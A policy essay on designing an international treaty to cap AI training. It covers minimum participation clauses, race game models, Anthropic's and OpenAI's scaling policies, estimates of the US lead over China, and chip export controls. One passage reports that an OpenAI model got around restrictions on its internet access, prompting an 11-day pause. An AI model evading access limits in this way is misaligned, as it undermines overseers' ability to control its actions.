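### How minimum participation clauses work

Treaties usually address countries' fear of joining alone with a minimum participation clause, which prevents the treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. The 2015 Paris Agreement had to be joined by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It took effect on 4 November 2016, less than 11 months after governments adopted it.

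No single country could stop the Paris Agreement from taking effect. By the UN's figures, China produced about 20% of emissions, the United States 18% and Russia 7.5%. If China and the United States had both stayed out, the remaining countries would still have accounted for about 62%. If Russia had also refused, the total would have fallen just below the required 55%. Countries also had less reason to hold out than they would over a cap on AI training, because each wrote its own climate target.

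The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. These states took part in the 1996 disarmament conference in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but it is not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

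The list was long partly because Britain, China and Russia wanted to be sure that India, Pakistan and Israel would be bound too. India, which had already rejected the treaty, objected to the pressure and blocked agreement in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it with the list unchanged. Naming a country can therefore strengthen its opposition as well as give it a veto.

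### Which countries should a treaty name?

The race between countries A and B shows when a veto is worth granting. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. Compared with both racing, A gains 2 from a treaty that B joins and loses 1 from a treaty without B.

Suppose A has ratified and B has a 50% chance of doing so. If the treaty can start without B, A gains 2 half the time and loses 1 half the time, an average gain of 0.5. If the treaty has to wait for B, A's average gain is 1, because it loses nothing when B refuses.

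Now suppose A and B have both ratified, and the treaty would also benefit if ten countries with small AI industries joined. Each has a 90% chance of ratifying in time, and A's gain of 2 falls by 0.1 for each one that doesn't. If the treaty can start without them, one will be missing on average, and A's average gain is 1.9. If it needs all ten, the chance that they all ratify is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and A's average gain falls to about 0.7.

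More generally, let q be the chance that a country joins a treaty, V the other members' gain if it does, and v their gain from a treaty without it. If the treaty can start without that country, members gain qV + (1 − q)v on average. If it can't, they gain qV. Requiring the country to join before the treaty starts therefore helps members only if v is negative, meaning a treaty without it is worse than none, or if the requirement raises q enough to outweigh the loss of (1 − q)v.

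Requiring a particular country to join before a treaty takes effect can make that country more likely to join if it wants the treaty but hopes to benefit from others' restraint while staying out. If it refused, there would be no treaty. But the country can also use its veto to demand concessions.

After the United States repudiated the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. It required ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia 17%. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

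A treaty that doesn't require any particular country to ratify can instead put pressure on a major power to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, from any countries, and was due to take effect on 29 April 1997. The US Senate approved it five days earlier. Supporters had warned that if the country stayed out, American chemical companies would face trade restrictions and the United States would have no say in how inspections began. But the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, so it had to give up far less to join than it would under a cap on AI training.

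### What should an AI treaty require?

A treaty capping training runs should take effect only once both the United States and China have joined, since either would probably see a cap without the other as worse than none. The treaty might also require its members to hold a set share of the world's advanced AI chips, such as 90%. No third country could then block the treaty alone unless it held more than 10%.

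The United States and China might not need to wait for other countries. MIRI's draft estimates that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty could start with those two and release them after 18 months if a serious competitor elsewhere had still not joined.

An AI treaty that starts only once rivals join would also need a clause releasing members if a rival leaves, because a participation clause protects them only at the start. Under general treaty law, a treaty with many parties doesn't end just because some leave and membership falls below the original minimum. The Paris Agreement, for example, stayed in force after the United States left. If China left an AI treaty, the United States could still be bound by it.

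MIRI's draft is meant to prevent this by making it hard to leave. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over to outside control. But a government that had decided to race would have little reason to comply. The draft's commentary mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips. Such switches would make leaving much less attractive, but an enemy or hacker who gained control of them could disable a country's AI industry.

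A legislature could also write a participation condition into national law. An American bill might cap training runs once the president certified that China had an equivalent cap, and lift the American cap if China dropped its own. This would resemble the 1992 law that banned American nuclear tests only while other countries refrained from testing. A president who opposed the cap could block it by never issuing the certificate. The bill could instead require the president to decide within 60 days of a Chinese announcement and to publish the reasons.

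### Should the leader go first?

The case against going first is that a country's lead may be too short to make a pause worthwhile. MIRI's November 2025 draft estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China didn't respond, the United States would lose its lead, and the most advanced developer could soon be one that had accepted no limits. The United States would also have paused without getting the Chinese cap it might have negotiated in exchange.

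The argument for going first is that some country may have to pause before a rival takes the idea seriously, and the leader has the most room to do so. A three-month pause would use up half of a six-month lead if Chinese developers continued at the same speed. Suppose the United States valued that loss at 0.5 in the race game. Mutual restraint is worth 2 more than racing, so the pause would make up for that loss if it raised the chance of mutual restraint by at least 25 percentage points.

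Waiting could also make an agreement harder to enforce. MIRI's draft warns that AI chips will spread while better methods reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs. A later agreement might therefore require monitoring many more places. If developers had already trained dangerous models, it would also have to control how people use them.

A rise of 25 points seems a lot to expect from a short pause that surprised the rival. Gorbachev's much longer halt to nuclear tests didn't persuade Reagan to join him. China would also struggle to tell a three-month pause from an ordinary gap between training runs unless the United States let it check. The odds would be better if Chinese officials had said privately how they would respond. Quiet talks like those before the 2014 climate announcement could show whether a first move was worth making.

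Both sides of this dispute could support preparations that don't slow American developers. MIRI's draft lists several, including locating AI chips, developing tamper-resistant monitoring hardware and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. A government with a register of its chips could offer to start a cap within weeks of its rival's ratification, while a government without a register might need months to find the chips first.

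## What changes when restraint depends on staying ahead?

A promise to slow down only while ahead gives a rival a reason to catch up, whereas a promise to slow down if the rival does gives it a reason to slow down too. Anthropic's safety policy includes a condition about being ahead. The US government has made neither kind of promise, but its officials insist on keeping the American lead, which leaves little room to give up any of it for safety.

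Suppose country A is eight months ahead of country B, meaning B's best systems are about as capable as A's were eight months ago. Suppose also that both countries normally progress at the same speed.

| A's promise | If B keeps going | If B accepts a limit |
|---|---|---|
| "I will stop while I am ahead" | A stops for eight months, B catches up, and A resumes | Both stop, and B stays eight months behind |
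| "I will stop if you stop" | A keeps going, and B stays eight months behind | Both stop, and B stays eight months behind |
| "I will stay at today's level if you never go beyond it" | A keeps going, and B stays eight months behind | B reaches A's level after eight months, and both stay there |

Under the lead condition, B catches up if it races and stays behind if it stops. Under either matching promise, racing doesn't bring B any closer, because A races too. The common cap is the best offer for B and the hardest for A to accept, because B can catch up without breaking it.

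### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It applied regardless of what competitors did, except that Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without equivalent protection.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The latest version found is 3.4, from July. Two of the policy's commitments can require a delay, and both depend on competitors. Both also cover only "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

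The lead condition applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Under the other commitment, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay if it has to.

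Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two other companies are about to build a highly capable model, and one of the others has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe, so nothing obliges it to wait. In April, however, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the current text adds that it would strongly consider doing so.

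Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on all developers. It argues that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

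Some critics had understood the old policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, and objected that Anthropic was dropping it just as it might start to matter. Anthropic now judges the size of its own lead, and can avoid a costly delay by judging that lead to be small. The new policy doesn't say how many months count as "significant". If several companies adopted the same condition and none had a significant lead, none of them would have to stop.

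### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its own requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system that has such a capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

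This works like a step-down promise. A developer in second place can trigger it by releasing a dangerous enough model, so it doesn't depend on who is ahead.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this provision. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others may weaken their safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to misuse a model and a competitor's block 60%, OpenAI could in principle go down to 61%. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, since people who can already misuse the competitor's model gain less from weaker safeguards on OpenAI's. That condition becomes easier to meet as the competitor's safeguards get worse.

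OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). At the end of that month, it was working on a framework for its newer practices (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). A search found no published replacement by early December, so the 2025 clause still appears to be in force.

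### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the American lead over China range from months to years, partly because they measure different things. In November 2026, Dario Amodei said that American models seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months, and that the gaps between American companies are usually a few months at most, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The research group Epoch AI compared scores on an index that combines many tests, and estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making chips, according to The Straits Times.

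| Estimate | Size of the lead | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | At least a year, perhaps two | Not specified | A political claim with no stated method |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6–12 months | His judgement of the models | He runs one of the competitors |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Test scores of released models | Misses unreleased models, and nearly a year old |
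| MIRI's draft, November 2025 | About 6 months | How long China would need to catch up during an American pause | A forecast, and over a year old |
| Bessent, November 2026 | "Many years" | Chip-making | Says little directly about models |

Bessent's estimate and Amodei's can both be right. Chinese developers have bought or rented American chips and found ways to do more with fewer of them, so the United States is years ahead in chips but only months ahead in models.

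Measures based on released models leave out the ones companies keep to themselves. OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it meets the company's safety standards (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), so the best American models are probably more capable than the public ones. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

A better common measure would help. OpenAI's proposal favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

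A lead condition is therefore hard to apply and easy to manipulate. A rival could hide its progress to keep the leader stopped, or exaggerate its progress to discredit the leader's promise.

### How much time does a lead buy?

If A leads by L months and stops while B continues at its usual speed, A can wait at most L months before B catches up. After s months, A's lead is L − s months. For example, a five-month halt reduces an eight-month lead to three months.

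If A slows to half speed instead of stopping, it loses half a month of its lead every month, so an eight-month lead lasts 16 months. By then A has given up eight months of progress, the same as if it had stopped for eight months.

A government that wants to stay ahead can slow down less, because each month of restraint shortens its lead by a month. If A has an eight-month lead and insists on keeping at least six months of it, it can halt for only two. If it insists on keeping the whole lead, it can't slow down at all unless B does.

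A's lead may also run out before the safety work is finished. If A needs a year to make a dangerous type of model safe, an eight-month lead ends four months too early. A then has to choose between resuming without the safeguards and falling behind. A matching promise has no such deadline as long as both sides keep it.

These sums assume that B takes eight months to make the progress A made in eight. B might take less time. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI itself. If B's developers sped up in the same way, they could close an eight-month gap in four months. But if B learns by copying A's models, it might take longer, because it would have nothing new to copy once A stopped.

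By Amodei's figures, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if developers made no other progress in the meantime, though they could do other work.

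### Protecting the lead with export controls

The United States tries to lengthen its lead by slowing China down. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them to provide such access (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

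The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used earlier for hidden training runs, that many chips could do about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above that level, which is far less than the largest models need. The rule exempts systems that recommend products on shopping sites and posts on social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for smuggling.

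If the controls made Chinese progress 20% slower, the United States could halt for ten months instead of eight. If it didn't halt, its lead would grow by about 2.4 months a year. Past estimates of the gap can't show whether strict controls would have this effect, because the controls in place at the time had large holes. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the department abandoned an earlier rule in 2025 but took until November 2026 to replace it. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

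Supporters of this policy who worry about accidents argue that a lead allows time for safety. Amodei says that the United States must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, but that it should go slowly enough to build it safely. Bessent instead said that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He didn't promise to use any of that lead to slow down.

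### Does a lead make restraint affordable?

Nuclear testing gives some support to the claim that a lead makes restraint easier for the leader. After 1992, the United States could give up tests partly because it already had so much test data. But a lead in AI may last for months, while a lead in test data lasts for decades. The American lead also made restraint harder for the Soviet Union to accept, and in 1961 it gave the Soviets a reason to resume testing.

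AI companies' own pauses suggest that a developer doesn't need much of a lead to stop briefly. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around restrictions on its internet access (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). InfoCom reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller experiments continue, so the real delay will be shorter, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't worried.

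Neither company presented these decisions as depending on a lead, but both want common rules for anything more ambitious. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards so that careful developers would not lose out to others, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Amodei wants legislation. A developer may be able to accept a six-week delay on its own, but a six-month delay could cause it to fall behind a competitor that had trailed it by three months.

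A government that believes it is ahead won't necessarily restrain itself. Trump gives the largest estimate of the American lead in AI models and is among those most opposed to slowing down. A lead makes restraint possible if a government already wants it, but a government intent on winning will see its lead as something to protect.

### Do export controls make China less willing to match?

China has objected to American restrictions since at least the Geneva talks of 2024. American officials seem to think the controls strain relations with China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed some restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

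The Shenzhen summit still went ahead three days after the November rule, and by Bessent's account the two leaders agreed there to keep humans involved in military decisions. The agreement shows that China will still make promises that require little of it while the controls are in place. It doesn't show whether China would accept a cap on training, because the United States hasn't offered one.

In theory, controls could even make China more willing to accept mutual restraint, but controls that work too well could remove the leader's interest in it. Suppose the winner of a race gets 4 and the loser gets 0, while mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side. Each side then prefers restraint if its chance of winning is below 75%, so both prefer it only when China's chance is between 25% and 75%. If controls cut China's chance from 40% to 20%, China wants a deal even more, but the leader, whose chance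 rises to 80%, no longer wants one.

That example leaves out trust and B's efforts to escape the controls. B may see the controls as proof that A intends to win, and conclude that A would use a deal to keep B behind. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for a cap.

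The controls may also make a cap harder to check. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia leaves records with the operator, which could show how much computation it has used. If the company moves to Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre, the United States cannot get the equivalent records.

On this evidence, the controls probably make China less likely to promise anything that requires a large sacrifice, mainly by reducing trust. But the size of the effect is unknown, and China might refuse a cap for other reasons even if the United States lifted every restriction.

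### Can one pledge contain both conditions?

A leading country, A, could promise to hold back only if its rival, B, does the same and only while A stays ahead. This is worse for B than a promise that depends only on B's restraint. B could keep to a cap on computation, catch up by finding better training methods within it, and then see A abandon the cap. American talk of joint guardrails could become an offer of this kind if Washington also insisted that its laboratories always lead.

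The two conditions work better as alternatives, so that A holds back while it has a comfortable lead or while B holds back too. With a lead of eight months, A might stop large training runs for three months and publish what B would have to do for the halt to continue. If B did what was asked, A would continue the halt for as long as B held back, even if B caught up. If B did nothing, A would resume with a lead of about five months.

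B could still use the three months to gain ground and then refuse to agree. A could lose less ground by halting for one month at first and extending the halt each time B took a step that A could check, such as opening a data centre to inspectors. A's lead would then limit how long it could wait for B's answer, but would not give B a reason to catch up after agreeing.
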